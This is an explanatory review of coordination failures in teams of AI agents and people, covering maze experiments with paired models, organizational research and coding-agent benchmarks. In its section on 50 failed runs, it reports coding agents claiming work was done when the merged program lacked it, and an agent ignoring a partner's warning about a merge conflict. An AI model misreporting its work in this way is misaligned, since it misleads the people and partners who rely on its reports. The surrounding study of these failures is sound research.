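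Requiring a confirmation makes Ann and Bob less likely to meet. If Bob goes after receiving Ann's message, and Ann goes only after Bob confirms, they meet on 98% of film nights instead of 99%. The chance that someone goes alone stays at about 1%, but that person is now Bob. Repeating the message works better. If losses are independent, Ann can send three copies and go, and Bob will miss all three only once in a million film nights.

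Many tasks also don't require simultaneous action. Halpern and Moses define weaker forms of common knowledge that are enough when everyone only has to act eventually, or within a fixed time of one another. Many real systems can achieve these weaker forms. One of them may be enough for two agents that switch to a new file format within the same hour, provided the old format works in the meantime.

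Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by making information public. In another puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss, two children with muddy foreheads can each see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know, and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. Each then realizes that the other would have said yes after seeing a clean forehead, so when the father asks again, both say yes. This wouldn't work if he had told each child in private, because neither would know what the other had heard. Similarly, if everything a group of processors knows comes from a shared memory, whatever one of them knows is common knowledge. Information that each processor has by virtue of belonging to the system can also be common knowledge, such as an instruction that every agent knows is in every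 agent's prompt.

### Checking that a message was understood

A listener may receive a message and still misunderstand it. In 1991 the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described how people deal with this through grounding, which means establishing that they have understood each other. Before treating a message as finished, a speaker looks for evidence that the listener understood it, such as a nod, an "uh-huh" or a relevant reply. The listener may repeat a whole phone number, because one wrong digit matters. Clark and Brennan argued that people aim for enough understanding for their current purpose, so they stop long before the endless confirmations of the two generals.

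Language models often do too little of this work. Khatua and colleagues found that coding agents sent vague, poorly timed and inaccurate messages. A study with a simpler task shows more clearly how such misunderstandings arise.

### Mazes with half the map

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested 32 models from 2025 or slightly earlier on six-by-six mazes, where the shortest route usually took seven to nine steps. Each of two agents received a map with about half the squares hidden, and together the maps showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move and could take only one step at a time. They could write whatever they liked, for up to 50 turns. Another model, GPT-4.1, then extracted the agreed route from the transcript, and a program checked it under many possible coordinate systems.

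For comparison, each model also solved mazes alone, either with the full map or with both half-maps. About half the models solved nearly every maze with the full map. Around a third did significantly worse with two half-maps, and almost all did worse when each half went to a separate copy of the model. The table shows results for some of these pairs. Progress is the share of the shortest route the agents had covered when they stopped, so a pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75.

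| Model, paired with a copy of itself | Average progress | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.85 | 72% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Grok-3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.38 | 5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |

Davidson and colleagues mostly report how much of the route each pair covered, which makes the weaker pairs look better than they were. GPT-4.1-mini covered 39% of the route on average but almost never reached the goal. GPT-5's few failures came from the grading program, which couldn't interpret its coordinates, so the gap had already closed for the best model of 2025, at least in mazes this small. Claude Sonnet 4's score is also too low, because its copies sometimes split up to explore separately, which the grading program couldn't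 handle.

### Rows and columns

In one maze, two Grok-3 agents wrote coordinates in opposite orders. The first agent put the row before the column without saying so. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) read the same either way, so they gave the second agent no clue to the order, and it put the column first. It reported a wall at (1,2), meaning column 1, row 2, but the first agent read this as row 1, column 2. The first agent's own map showed an open path there, but it deferred to the second agent, writing "I agree that (1,2) is a wall based on your map". The agents then chose to move down, into the actual wall. The first agent had also mistakenly listed that square as open, although its map didn't show it.

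Both codes are perfect in Lewis's sence, but the agents failed because they mixed them. Using English didn't prevent this, contrary to the rich-language assumption. Reversing the coordinates moves every square except the six on the diagonal, which include the start and goal, so agreeing on those two squares didn't show that the agents shared a code. The first agent had a warning, since two correct maps of the same maze can't disagree about a square. It could have asked whether (1,2) was to the right of the start or below it. A designer could also have specified the notation in advance.

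Grok-3-mini handled a disagreement better. When its partner, Gemini 2.5 Flash, objected that a square was a wall, Grok-3-mini replied that Gemini's earlier message had listed it as open. Gemini checked its map again and admitted the mistake.

To measure grounding more broadly, Davidson and colleagues had models annotate conversations from 53 pairings. Pairs scored higher if they agreed on the start and goal, shared their maps, and combined them early. This score correlated with average progress (0.69). Agents that planned more than three moves ahead made more progress (0.75) than those that didn't (0.47), but planning ahead seemed to help only when the agents had also done some grounding, since an agent can't plan a route through squares it hasn't heard about. The analysis controlled for the models' strength, but it is observational, so it can't establish that grounding caused the progress.

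### Who speaks first

The same two models could do much better or worse depending on which one spoke first. The table shows the share of mazes that some of the mixed pairs solved. "Stronger" means the model that did better when paired with a copy of itself.

| Stronger and weaker model | Stronger speaks first | Weaker speaks first |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-4.1-mini | 52% | 31% |
| Grok-3-mini and GPT-4.1 | 69% | 49% |
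| GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano | 65% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 34% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1 | 36% | 54% |

When o3 opened the conversation, it explained its coordinate system, listed every square on its map and asked for the missing ones. GPT-4.1-mini typically opened by suggesting a step to the right. When o3 replied to an opening like this, it partly imitated its partner's style and discussed only the next few squares. The last two rows show that strength alone doesn't determine success. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to write short messages, which worked with copies of itself but left weaker partners without information they needed.

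Davidson and colleagues used this effect in a method they call relay inference, in which a strong model opens the conversation and a weaker, cheaper one then replaces it. A single opening message from o3 greatly improved the results of pairs of GPT-4.1-mini agents and pairs of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agents. In the reverse arrangement, two weak agents began and o3 later replaced one of them, which helped less the longer the weak agents had already talked.

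At its first turn, o3 had seen only half the map, so it couldn't give its partner the solution. But its message both established a notation and passed on all of o3's half of the map. The partner then had both halves and faced a task close to the one single models had solved alone. Telling weak agents which coordinates to use, without sharing any squares, would separate the effect of the notation from the effect of sharing the map.

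### Poor communication or a longer conversation

Working in pairs also takes many turns, and models may lose track in long conversations regardless of the partner. Davidson and colleagues respond that most conversations ended within 20 to 40 messages, with a median message length under 100 tokens (short pieces of text), so they totaled roughly 4,000 tokens at most, far less than these models can process. Few failures came from reaching the 50-turn limit.

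This rules out a lack of space or time, but not the build-up of small errors. If a pair gets each move right 95% of the time, it completes an eight-step route only 0.95⁸ = 66% of the time. A single model wrote its whole route at once and could then review it, which the pairs could not do. The prompt also told the agents to hurry because their game was timed, which may have discouraged them from exchanging maps first. A fairer comparison would give one agent both half-maps and make it move one step per turn.

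The effect of speaking order is better evidence that communication matters. Both orders involve the same models, rules and turn limit, so task length can't explain why o3 and GPT-4.1-mini solved 52% of mazes in one order and 31% in the other. It remains uncertain how much of the overall gap is due to communication.

### What to put in a message

Honest messages that both agents understand can still leave out information that would change their decision. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small example in which Alice and Bob must choose between two actions. Alice knows two facts and Bob knows one, and what each fact implies about the right action depends on the others. Suppose that, given only Alice's first fact, action 1 has a 70% chance of being right. Adding Bob's fact lowers this to 55%, and adding Alice's second fact lowers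 it to 45%, so they should choose action 2.

If Alice and Bob share only their preferred actions, Alice says "action 1". Bob still prefers action 1 at 55%, so he says the same, and Alice never learns that his fact counted against it. If they share probabilities instead, she hears "55%", works out what Bob knows, and switches. With the values that Shi and colleagues use, agents who share only their preferred actions make the wrong choice a quarter of the time.

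Shi and colleagues then tested four models on mazes like those of Davidson and colleagues. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano solved almost none when they could write freely to their own copies, although GPT-5.4-nano solved over 85% when it had the full map. For three of the four models, exchanging probabilities for the next move worked no better than exchanging preferred moves, because the stated probabilities were unreliable. The researchers therefore trained a small program to correct the probabilities, so that moves rated at 70% would be right about 70% of the time. This at least doubled each model's success rate after four rounds of messages.

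In at least one case, the mazes' shared layout explains the improvement. Every maze ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with even odds on down and right worked about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better than the crude rule, so GPT-5's probabilities probably did contain some useful information about the particular maze.

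## How organizations coordinate people who share a goal

A company that puts two people on one job has to get them both to contribute, and it has to make their contributions fit together. Researchers who study organizations call the first problem cooperation and the second coordination. *The Two Facets of Collaboration* (Gulati, Wohlgezogen and Zhelyazkov, 2012) applies this distinction to alliances between companies. Cooperation fails when a partner contributes less than it promised or claims more than its share. Coordination fails when the partners leave out a crucial step, put resources in the wrong place, or produce incompatible parts, which can happen even if their interests align perfectly.

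Some studies put the failure rate of alliances well above 50%. Most researchers have blamed conflicting interests, but Gulati and colleagues argue that they have paid too little attention to coordination. *Coordination Problems in the Theory of the Firm* (2010), a post on the blog Organizations and Markets, makes the same criticism of economists who study why firms exist. It adds that much of the older research on organizational design is about coordination, so the neglect is uneven, as it is in AI.

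Withholding free help is a cooperation failure under this distinction, since the problem is willingness. Ann and Bob's failure to match is a coordination failure. Economists also use "coordination failure" for cases where people contribute too little because they doubt that others will contribute, which Gulati and colleagues would count as a cooperation problem.

### How tasks depend on one another

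The amount of coordination a job needs depends on how its parts are connected. In *Organizations in Action* (1967), the sociologist James Thompson distinguished three kinds of interdependence. The table gives illustrative examples.

| Interdependence | Connection | Example | Form of coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Units work separately and their results add up | Branches of a bank | Rules and standard procedures |
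| Sequential | One unit's output is the next unit's input | An assembly line | Plans and schedules |
| Reciprocal | Each unit's output is the other's input | Designers of a car's engine and body | Mutual adjustment |

Mutual adjustment means that people exchange information and adapt to one another as they work. Raveendran, Silvestri and Gulati (2020) explain in *The Role of Interdependence in the Micro-Foundations of Organization Design* that it takes the most communication and decision-making. If each of 16 people has to adjust to all the others, 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs have to coordinate. If they work in four groups of four, and only one member of each group deals with the other groups, 4 × 6 + 6 = 30 pairs do.

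Thompson expected organizations to limit the effort they spend on coordination in this way. According to the list of his claims in *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019), they first put reciprocally dependent jobs in the same small group, then place sequentially dependent groups next to each other, and only then cluster similar units under common rules. While each of Carlini's compiler agents had a different failing test to fix, their work was close to pooled, so they needed little more than a rule for claiming tasks.

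Managers can also change how much people depend on one another. Ruth Wageman, who studied repair teams at Xerox, pointed out that manufacturing workers can each make one part independently or learn one another's jobs and build the whole product together. Raveendran and colleagues report that across Wageman's studies, members of more interdependent teams cooperated, learned and helped more. If a company separates everyone's work to reduce the need for coordination, its employees may therefore help one another less.

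### When one person has to predict another

Tasks can depend on each other even when the people doing them don't need to communicate. Puranam, Raveendran and Knudsen (2012), in *Organization design*, call two tasks interdependent if the value of doing one changes when someone also does the other. The people doing them are also epistemically interdependent if one person's best choice depends on predicting what the other will do.

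Suppose Ann makes a plug and Bob makes the socket for it. If Ann finishes first, Bob can measure her plug. If both follow a published standard, neither needs to know anything else about the other's work. But if they start at the same time without a standard, each has to predict the other's dimensions. The plug is useless without the socket in all three cases, but Ann and Bob face the matching game only in the last one.

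Working at the same time can still be worthwhile. Suppose each part takes 5 days and Bob has to remake his socket if it doesn't fit, which happens with probability *p*. Working one after the other takes 10 days, while working at the same time takes 5 + 5*p* days on average, which is less unless a mismatch is certain. But the average total labour rises from 10 to 10 + 5*p* days, and the calculation leaves out the time it takes to discover a mismatch.

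### Coordination neglect

People who divide up work often underestimate how hard it will be to put the pieces back together. Heath and Staudenmayer (2000), in *Coordination neglect*, attribute this to people's everyday theories about organizing. People focus on splitting up the task and on the quality of the specialist parts, and they underrate integration and communication.

One of their examples is a classroom exercise in which teams race to build a copy of a Lego figure. Teams tend to assign each member a body part and then find that the parts don't fit together. Examples like this make the bias plausible, but they can't establish how common it is or how much harm it does. A team that neglected the quality of its parts would also fail, though people may be less likely to remember that kind of failure.

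The evidence that people overrate how well they communicate is firmer. In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, then at Stanford University, asked people to tap out the rhythm of well-known songs and predict how often a listener would name the song. The tappers predicted that listeners would succeed about half the time, but they succeeded only 2.5% of the time. A tapper hears the melody in her head and finds it hard to imagine hearing only knocks. The Grok-3 agent similarly never specified whether it wrote rows or columns first, because it could already interpret its own notation.

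### When the least effort decides the result

Some groups can do only as well as their least active member, such as a team whose report isn't finished until the last section arrives. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied this problem with the minimum-effort game. Each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. In a later version with slightly lower payoffs, a player who chooses *e* in a group whose lowest choice is *m* earns, in dollars,

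0.20 + 0.20*m* − 0.10*e*.

If everyone chooses 7, each earns $0.90, and if everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.30. Every level of effort is an equilibrium if all players choose it, and they all rank the seven equilibria the same way. High effort is risky because a player who chooses 7 loses $0.30 if anyone else chooses 1, while choosing 1 guarantees $0.30. The game is a Stag Hunt with seven levels, so it isn't a common-interest game in the strict sense.

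The risk of choosing 7 grows quickly with the size of the group. Suppose each of the others chooses 7 with probability *p* and otherwise chooses 1. In a group of *n*, choosing 7 earns 1.20*p*ⁿ⁻¹ − 0.30 on average, which is more than the certain $0.30 from choosing 1 only if *p*ⁿ⁻¹ is above 1/2. That means *p* has to be above 50% with one partner and above 94% in a group of 12.

Several experiments show this pattern. The table shows the lowest choice in the fifth round, based on figures from *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006).

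| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

The last row comes from van Huyck and colleagues' experiment, in which all seven large groups had fallen to 1 after the third round. In *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, Crawford (1991) argues that uncertainty about the other players drives such results. Nobody gains from the collapse, and any player would choose 7 if they were sure the others would too. Talking doesn't reliably solve the problem. Weber cites experiments in which communication helped small groups, but large groups still found it hard to coordinate.

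### Growing a group slowly

Large firms often coordinate well, so these experiments must be missing something. Weber suspected it was growth, because most firms start small, when coordination is easy. He had groups of 12 students play the minimum-effort game in three conditions. Five groups had all 12 members from the start, and in each the lowest choice fell to 1.

The other groups started with two players and added the rest slowly, almost always one at a time, over 22 rounds. In nine sessions, everyone knew that the newcomers had seen the lowest choice in every earlier round. When these groups first reached 12 members, the lowest choice was 7 in three sessions, between 3 and 5 in three, and 1 in three. In three other sessions, the newcomers waited in another room and knew nothing of the earlier results. The lowest choice in all three of these sessions had fallen to 1 by the time the groups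 had eight members.

The sample is small. If each session counts as one observation, the advantage over groups that started large has a one-sided p-value of just under 0.1. But groups of this size had never reached 7 in the earlier experiments. The sessions with uninformed newcomers also show that slow growth alone isn't enough. Newcomers need to know what the group has been doing, and existing members need to know that the newcomers have this information.

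A group's past experience can also make coordination harder. In one session, the lowest choice fell by 1 when the group grew, and several members came to expect this and lowered their own choices in advance. In a related experiment, four participants acting as managers each decided when to add people to a group. All four added people too quickly at first. Two started again at a slower pace and reached 12 members with lowest choices of 6 and 7.

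Large groups can also form without a fixed schedule. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let players leave groups and let groups merge, in a version of the game where larger groups could earn more. Large groups with high effort prevailed in most of the communities they studied. Small groups that already worked at full effort set the norm, and doubters who joined eventually followed it.

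### Merging two groups with different codes

A group's shared history can also make it harder to work with another group. Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, created small "firms" of two students who had the same 16 pictures of offices. In each round, one student, the manager, described eight of the pictures, and the other had to pick them out in the right order. Each student earned $1 minus a third of a cent for every second they took, so both wanted to finish quickly.

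Pairs soon developed a private shorthand. One pair began with a long description of three people, their clothes and the charts on their computers, and after several rounds just said "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling". The average time fell from 249 seconds in the first round to 48 in the twentieth.

The researchers then merged two pairs by having one manager describe pictures to two employees at once, her own and one from the other firm. The table shows the average times in the 11 sessions.

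| Rounds | Average time |
|---|---|
| Last five before the merger | 52 seconds |
| First round after the merger | 130 seconds |
| First five after the merger | 111 seconds |
| Next five | 61 seconds |

All 11 merged firms were slower in their first five rounds than the original pairs had been in their last five. The manager's original employee slowed down too, because she had to wait while the manager explained things to the newcomer. Groups that had three members from the start learned as quickly as pairs, so having an extra listener didn't cause the slowdown.

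The experiment doesn't separate the conflict between two codes from the work of learning a new one. A newcomer with no experience would also have had to ask what "PowerPoint" meant. Weber and Camerer suggest that such a person might learn faster than someone from another firm. The best evidence for a conflict comes from individual exchanges. One manager told the new employee to look for the coffee mugs. The employee's old firm had called that picture "cupboard in back", so she asked about a cupboard. The annoyed manager told her to just look for the mugs, and the exchange delayed them further.

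Before the merger, the participants predicted how long the merged firm would take. They expected it to average 69 seconds over its ten rounds, but it averaged 86, and 33 of the 43 predictions were too optimistic. This directly measures the kind of bias that Heath and Staudenmayer describe. The participants had just spent 20 rounds developing a code of their own and could see both firms' times.

Members of the two firms also blamed each other. On a nine-point scale, the employees who changed firms rated their old manager's competence 6.7 and the new one's 4.8. Members of the acquiring firm also rated the newcomer's ability lower, although they acknowledged that the newcomer had the harder task. Coordination failures can therefore create hostility among people who started with the same interests. If the newcomer stops asking questions as a result, the two codes will take longer to merge.

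### Information that stays with one member

Groups can also fail to use what their members know. Suppose three people have to choose between two job candidates. Candidate A has six strengths and candidate B has four. All three know all of B's strengths, but each knows only two of A's, and no two know the same ones. If they vote before talking, they choose B because each knows of more strengths for B, although together they know enough to see that A is better. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

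Discussion can reveal A's other strengths, but facts that everybody already knows are more likely to come up. If three people each independently mention any given fact they know with probability 0.3, a fact that only one of them knows comes up 30% of the time, while a fact that all three know comes up 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of the time.

In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus tested how well groups pool information by having groups of four students discuss three imaginary candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When each member had read only part of it, fewer than a quarter did, although together they still had all of it. The students had no reason to hide anything, but they mostly supported the candidate they had preferred before the discussion.

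Language models have the same difficulty. In *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks* (2025), Yuxuan Li, Aoi Naito and Hirokazu Shirado gave such tasks to groups of agents running on GPT-4.1 and other leading models. The groups did worse than a single agent that had all the information. These models are now old. A designer can also have every agent list all its facts before any agent states a preference, much as o3 did when it opened a maze conversation by describing its whole map.

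### Whether helping a colleague is free

The students in these discussions could share a fact with almost no effort, but employees often can't. If Ann spends ten minutes on an answer that saves Bob an hour, the company gains 50 minutes overall, but Ann loses ten. Mutual help of this kind is a Prisoner's Dilemma for people who care only about their own time.

Sharing knowledge takes time, which is its most visible drawback, but it can also harm the person who shares. The only employee who understands the billing system becomes easier to replace once she has written down what she knows. Someone who shares an early idea may see another person get the credit, and someone who shares a wrong answer may look incompetent. In a 2010 review of research on knowledge sharing, Sheng Wang and Raymond Noe reported that employees who expect more drawbacks from sharing tend to share less. Many such studies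 rely on questionnaires, so they may partly measure how people justify their behaviour.

Much apparently free help inside firms therefore slightly disadvantages the helper, and withholding it may be a reasonable response to how the firm measures performance. Thompson's propositions suggest a remedy. According to Thompson, organizations judge units that depend on schedules by whether they fill their quotas, and units that depend on mutual adjustment by how much confidence other units express in them. Ann gets no credit under a quota for saving Bob an hour, but she might if Bob's opinion of her counted. But colleagues who rate each other can also trade favourable ratings.

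### Agents that designers can copy

An AI agent has no promotion to lose and doesn't need to stay irreplaceable, so status and credit give it little reason to withhold help unless a designer reintroduces those incentives. The simulated company that tested costless helping partly did this by displaying each agent's revenue. Helping also uses an agent's computation, much as it uses a person's time, and can distract the agent from its own work.

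Because AI agents can be copied, a designer can give every new agent the team's full history at once and tell all the agents that the others have it. This meets the condition that made growth work in Weber's experiment, without the slow schedule. Copies of one model may also find it easier to choose high effort together, but occasional lapses are still a problem in large groups. If each agent does its full part 99% of the time and otherwise does the minimum, then by the earlier formula, full effort is the better choice only in groups of up to 69. With 100 agents, the chance that all the others do their part is 0.99⁹⁹ = 37%, so a cautious agent would do the minimum. This applies only to work that one lapse can spoil, and a designer can often avoid the problem by checking each part and having another agent redo any that fall short.

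Merging teams of AI agents should also be easier in some respects than merging teams of people. A designer can start an agent afresh or give it a glossary, while a person can't forget the old firm's shorthand on request. This works only if someone notices that the teams use different shorthand. Agents from different companies may also have different built-in habits that a fresh start doesn't remove.

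Thompson's distinctions apply to agents with little change because they describe the work rather than who does it. Two agents editing interdependent parts of a program need to adjust to each other, however easily they can communicate. Easy communication makes this mutual adjustment easier, but misunderstandings can still occur, as they did in the mazes.

Coordination neglect may also carry over, because a person or an orchestrator still has to divide the work. An orchestrator is an agent or program that splits a task among other agents and combines their results. Researchers could test one much as Weber and Camerer tested their students, by asking it to predict how long the combined work will take and comparing the prediction with the actual time.

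## What goes wrong in teams of coding agents

Programming is a convenient test of coordination because software tests can show whether each agent's part works and whether the parts work together. Researchers built two large collections of such programming tasks in 2026. In CooperBench, by Khatua and colleagues, two agents know they are teammates, while in ParallACT they work for different developers and may not know about each other.

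### Two agents against one

CooperBench has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Khatua and colleagues wrote 34 pools of compatible features. Each pair of features from the same pool makes one task, so a pool of six gives 15 tasks. Either two agents get one feature each, or a single agent gets both. If the two agents' work doesn't merge automatically, a small model trained to fix trivial differences, such as indentation, attempts a repair.

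Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent. The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. The researchers suggest that easy tasks let agents put more effort into coordinating, while a single agent also fails many of the hardest ones.

The tasks were still practical when the work was divided. In the version of the paper that Khatua and colleagues presented in October 2026, pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, compared with three out of ten for agents. Pairs of agents running on the best models failed about half the time even when each agent could build its own feature alone.

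Larger teams did worse in a small experiment with 46 tasks. The success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four, so each extra agent cut it by about a third. These tasks were evidently easier than average, since pairs solved far more than 25% of them. None of the percentages matches a whole number of successes out of 46, so the different team sizes may not have faced the same tasks.

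### Why messages prevented conflicts but not failures

Khatua and colleagues tested five models. Agents spent up to 20% of their actions on messages, but each model succeeded about as often with messages as without. Messages did significantly reduce merge conflicts for four of the models. A merge conflict occurs when two people or agents change the same lines in different ways and the software can't tell which version to keep.

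Agents avoided conflicts more often when they planned early and named exact places in the code. The conflict rate was 29.4% when an agent sent a plan in its first turn and 51.5% when none did. Agents also mentioned more line numbers in runs without conflicts, an average of 32.6 compared with 22.5 in runs with conflicts. These are correlations, though runs with early planning had fewer conflicts at seven of eight difficulty levels.

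CooperBench distinguishes agreeing on where to edit from agreeing on what the code should do. Suppose Ann's agent writes a function that returns a time in seconds, and Bob's agent writes code elsewhere that treats the result as milliseconds. The changes merge without a conflict, but the program is wrong. In one CooperBench run, two agents divided the lines between them perfectly but still failed because they never discussed which parameter values to use.

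Some agents ignored clear warnings. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes a case in which one agent warned its partner that copying a section of its code into the partner's branch would create a merge conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part, and went ahead.

### What went wrong in 50 failed runs

Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed runs and assigned a cause to each.

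| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | An agent announced where it would add a list of filters, and its partner wrote code as if the list would not exist |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent promised to add a check and reported it as done, but the merged program didn't contain it |
| Communication | 26% | An agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer |

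With only 50 runs, each share has a margin of error of 12 to 14 percentage points, so the order of the causes is uncertain. But expectation and commitment together account for 74%, and in those runs an agent had stated its plan or made a promise. This helps explain why a messaging channel wasn't enough.

The commitment failures also show a limit of cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin gave reasons to believe a partner who would gain nothing by lying, but an honest partner can still be wrong when it says it has finished. The agents in CooperBench couldn't check these claims because each worked on its own copy of the program. Khatua and colleagues hypothesize that training makes this worse by teaching models to distrust claims they can't verify.

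### Scores of later models

CooperBench (2026) reported in May that two GPT-5.5 agents working as equal partners, who could copy each other's changes through Git, solved 51% of the tasks, compared with 56% for one agent. In a third arrangement, a lead agent built one feature, combined it with the other agent's work and repaired the result. These teams solved 61% or 62%, depending on the version.

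The gap between one agent and two equal partners therefore shrank from about half to about five points. The model, the software around it and access to Git had all changed since January, so the improvement isn't due to the model alone. On about 50 tasks, the gap was 4 points with one agent program and 14 with another, though samples this small are noisy. With the second program, CooperBench (2026) found no clear advantage for a team with a lead, which solved 58% of tasks while one agent solved 56%.

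Access to Git also created a new way to fail. In 32% of pairs, both agents submitted identical code, which CooperBench attributes to the agents copying each other's code until only one feature's solution was left. When pairs of equal partners failed, the combined program usually couldn't run the tests at all.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, excluded 183 of the 652 tasks because the tests required something that the instructions didn't make clear. In one case, the instructions called a parameter "compress", while the tests called it "compression". Another test accepted only the exact error message "Editing failed", which the instructions never mentioned. The table shows GPT-5.5's scores with and without these tasks.

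| Arrangement | All 652 tasks | Remaining 469 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.5% | 66.3% |
| Two equal partners | 50.5% | 59.1% |
| Lead and member | 61.8% | 74.4% |

The gap between one agent and two partners is slightly larger when the tasks with unfair tests are excluded, so those tests don't explain it. Du and colleagues did this audit while running their own system on the benchmark, and that system had passed only 21 of the excluded tasks. Excluding them could make their system look better than it is, but this is less of a problem for comparing arrangements that another team had already run.

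Not all later models have a gap as small as GPT-5.5's. On 47 tasks that passed the audit, a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent solved 26, while pairs solved 13.

### Requests from two developers

Two developers may each give an agent a request without anyone noticing that the requests affect the same code. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ParallACT to study this situation. ParallACT consists of 155 pairs of requests, 85 "contradictory" and 70 "complementary".

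In one contradictory pair, both requests concern a function that checks whether a variable name is valid. The first asks for stricter rules, such as rejecting accented letters. The second asks for an option to accept names with dots, such as "foo.bar". One agent rewrites the function without the option, and the other adds the option to the old version. "Contradictory" is misleading, because a single function can apply the new rules to each part of a dotted name. Either the researchers or GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a working joint solution for every such pair. The researchers kept a pair only if simply merging two correct individual solutions did not work.

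In complementary pairs, each request depends on the other. In one example, two agents work on a program that looks up security flaws in network devices. One agent makes the program recognize a certain kind of switch, and the other makes it choose software labels based on the device it has recognized. The program can produce the full list of labels for such a switch only if both parts work and use the same name for the device.

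### Comparing ways to divide the work

Mediratta and colleagues compared several arrangements by testing Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs. They also tested six configurations of open-weight models (three models in two agent programs) on all 155 pairs. The table shows how often both requests worked in the final program. Its last column gives Opus 4.8's token use on contradictory pairs, relative to one agent that had both requests.

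| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open-weight, contradictory | Open-weight, complementary | Relative token use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% | 1.00 |
| One agent that delegates both | 58% | 77% | 46% | 59% | 1.58 |
| One hand-off | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% | 1.18 |
| Four alternating turns | 50% | 80% | 52% | 70% | 1.88 |
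| Parallel, unaware | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% | 1.17 |
| Parallel, aware | 26% | 60% | 19% | 58% | 1.14 |
| Parallel, free messages | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% | 1.42 |
| Parallel, checkpoints | 22% | 71% | 27% | 64% | 1.63 |
| Parallel, partner's request revealed | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% | 2.74 |

In a hand-off, the second agent starts from the program the first has already changed. Parallel agents start at the same time from the same original program. Unaware agents don't know they have a partner, while aware agents know but can't send messages. With checkpoints, an agent is supposed to announce each change and agree on it with its partner before continuing. In the last arrangement, each agent can send messages and receives its partner's request word for word, with an instruction to solve both problems together.

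On contradictory pairs, Opus 4.8's score fell from 62% to 16% when two agents unaware of each other replaced one agent. A single hand-off recovered most of the loss with almost the same number of tokens. Telling the agents about each other made no significant difference for Opus 4.8, since the rise from 16% to 26% was only five more pairs. Checkpoints worked better when each agent had its own inbox instead of a shared file, reaching 32%, but the agents used 2.23 times as many tokens as one agent.

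Because some attempts fail, parallel work uses more tokens per success than these counts show. For each contradictory pair that succeeded, a hand-off used about 1.4 times as many tokens as one agent, agents shown their partner's request used about 3 times as many, and unaware agents used about 4.5 times as many.

### Agreements that came too late or weren't enough

The messages in ParallACT were mostly on topic. In Opus 4.8's runs, 88% of conversations about contradictory pairs dealt with the contested code, and 59% reached a concrete agreement. These conversations were better than the vague messages that Khatua and colleagues described. But agents left about a third of the messages unread, and they read fewer than a quarter before they started editing.

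Agents in ParallACT left messages unread partly because they had to check for them themselves. In CooperBench, new messages appeared automatically in the recipient's next prompt, but pairs of agents still failed, so automatic delivery would solve only part of the problem.

Some pairs agreed on a good design and failed anyway. In some runs, differences in quotation marks or line order were enough to cause a merge conflict. In others, each agent left the merging to its partner, or both avoided the contested code. These last two failures are like the version of the matching game in which the players need to make different choices, because either agent could have done the work but they needed to settle which one would.

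When Mediratta and colleagues showed agents their partner's request, the agents assigned the contested code to one of them in 85% of conversations about contradictory pairs of requests. Merge conflicts fell from 67% of runs to 18%. Pairs of agents that assigned an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for those that didn't, although they may also have had easier tasks. In 15% of conversations, one agent took on both requests and the other withdrew, which solves the problem by leaving all the work to a single agent.

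### Competence failures and integration failures

A team can fail because an agent did its own part badly or because two good parts don't fit together. Mediratta and colleagues separated these causes by testing each agent's changes alone. They counted a competence failure if an agent's changes failed that agent's tests, and an integration failure if both agents' changes passed alone but no way of combining them passed all the tests. This method works only for contradictory pairs, because complementary pairs have only one test, which covers the combined result.

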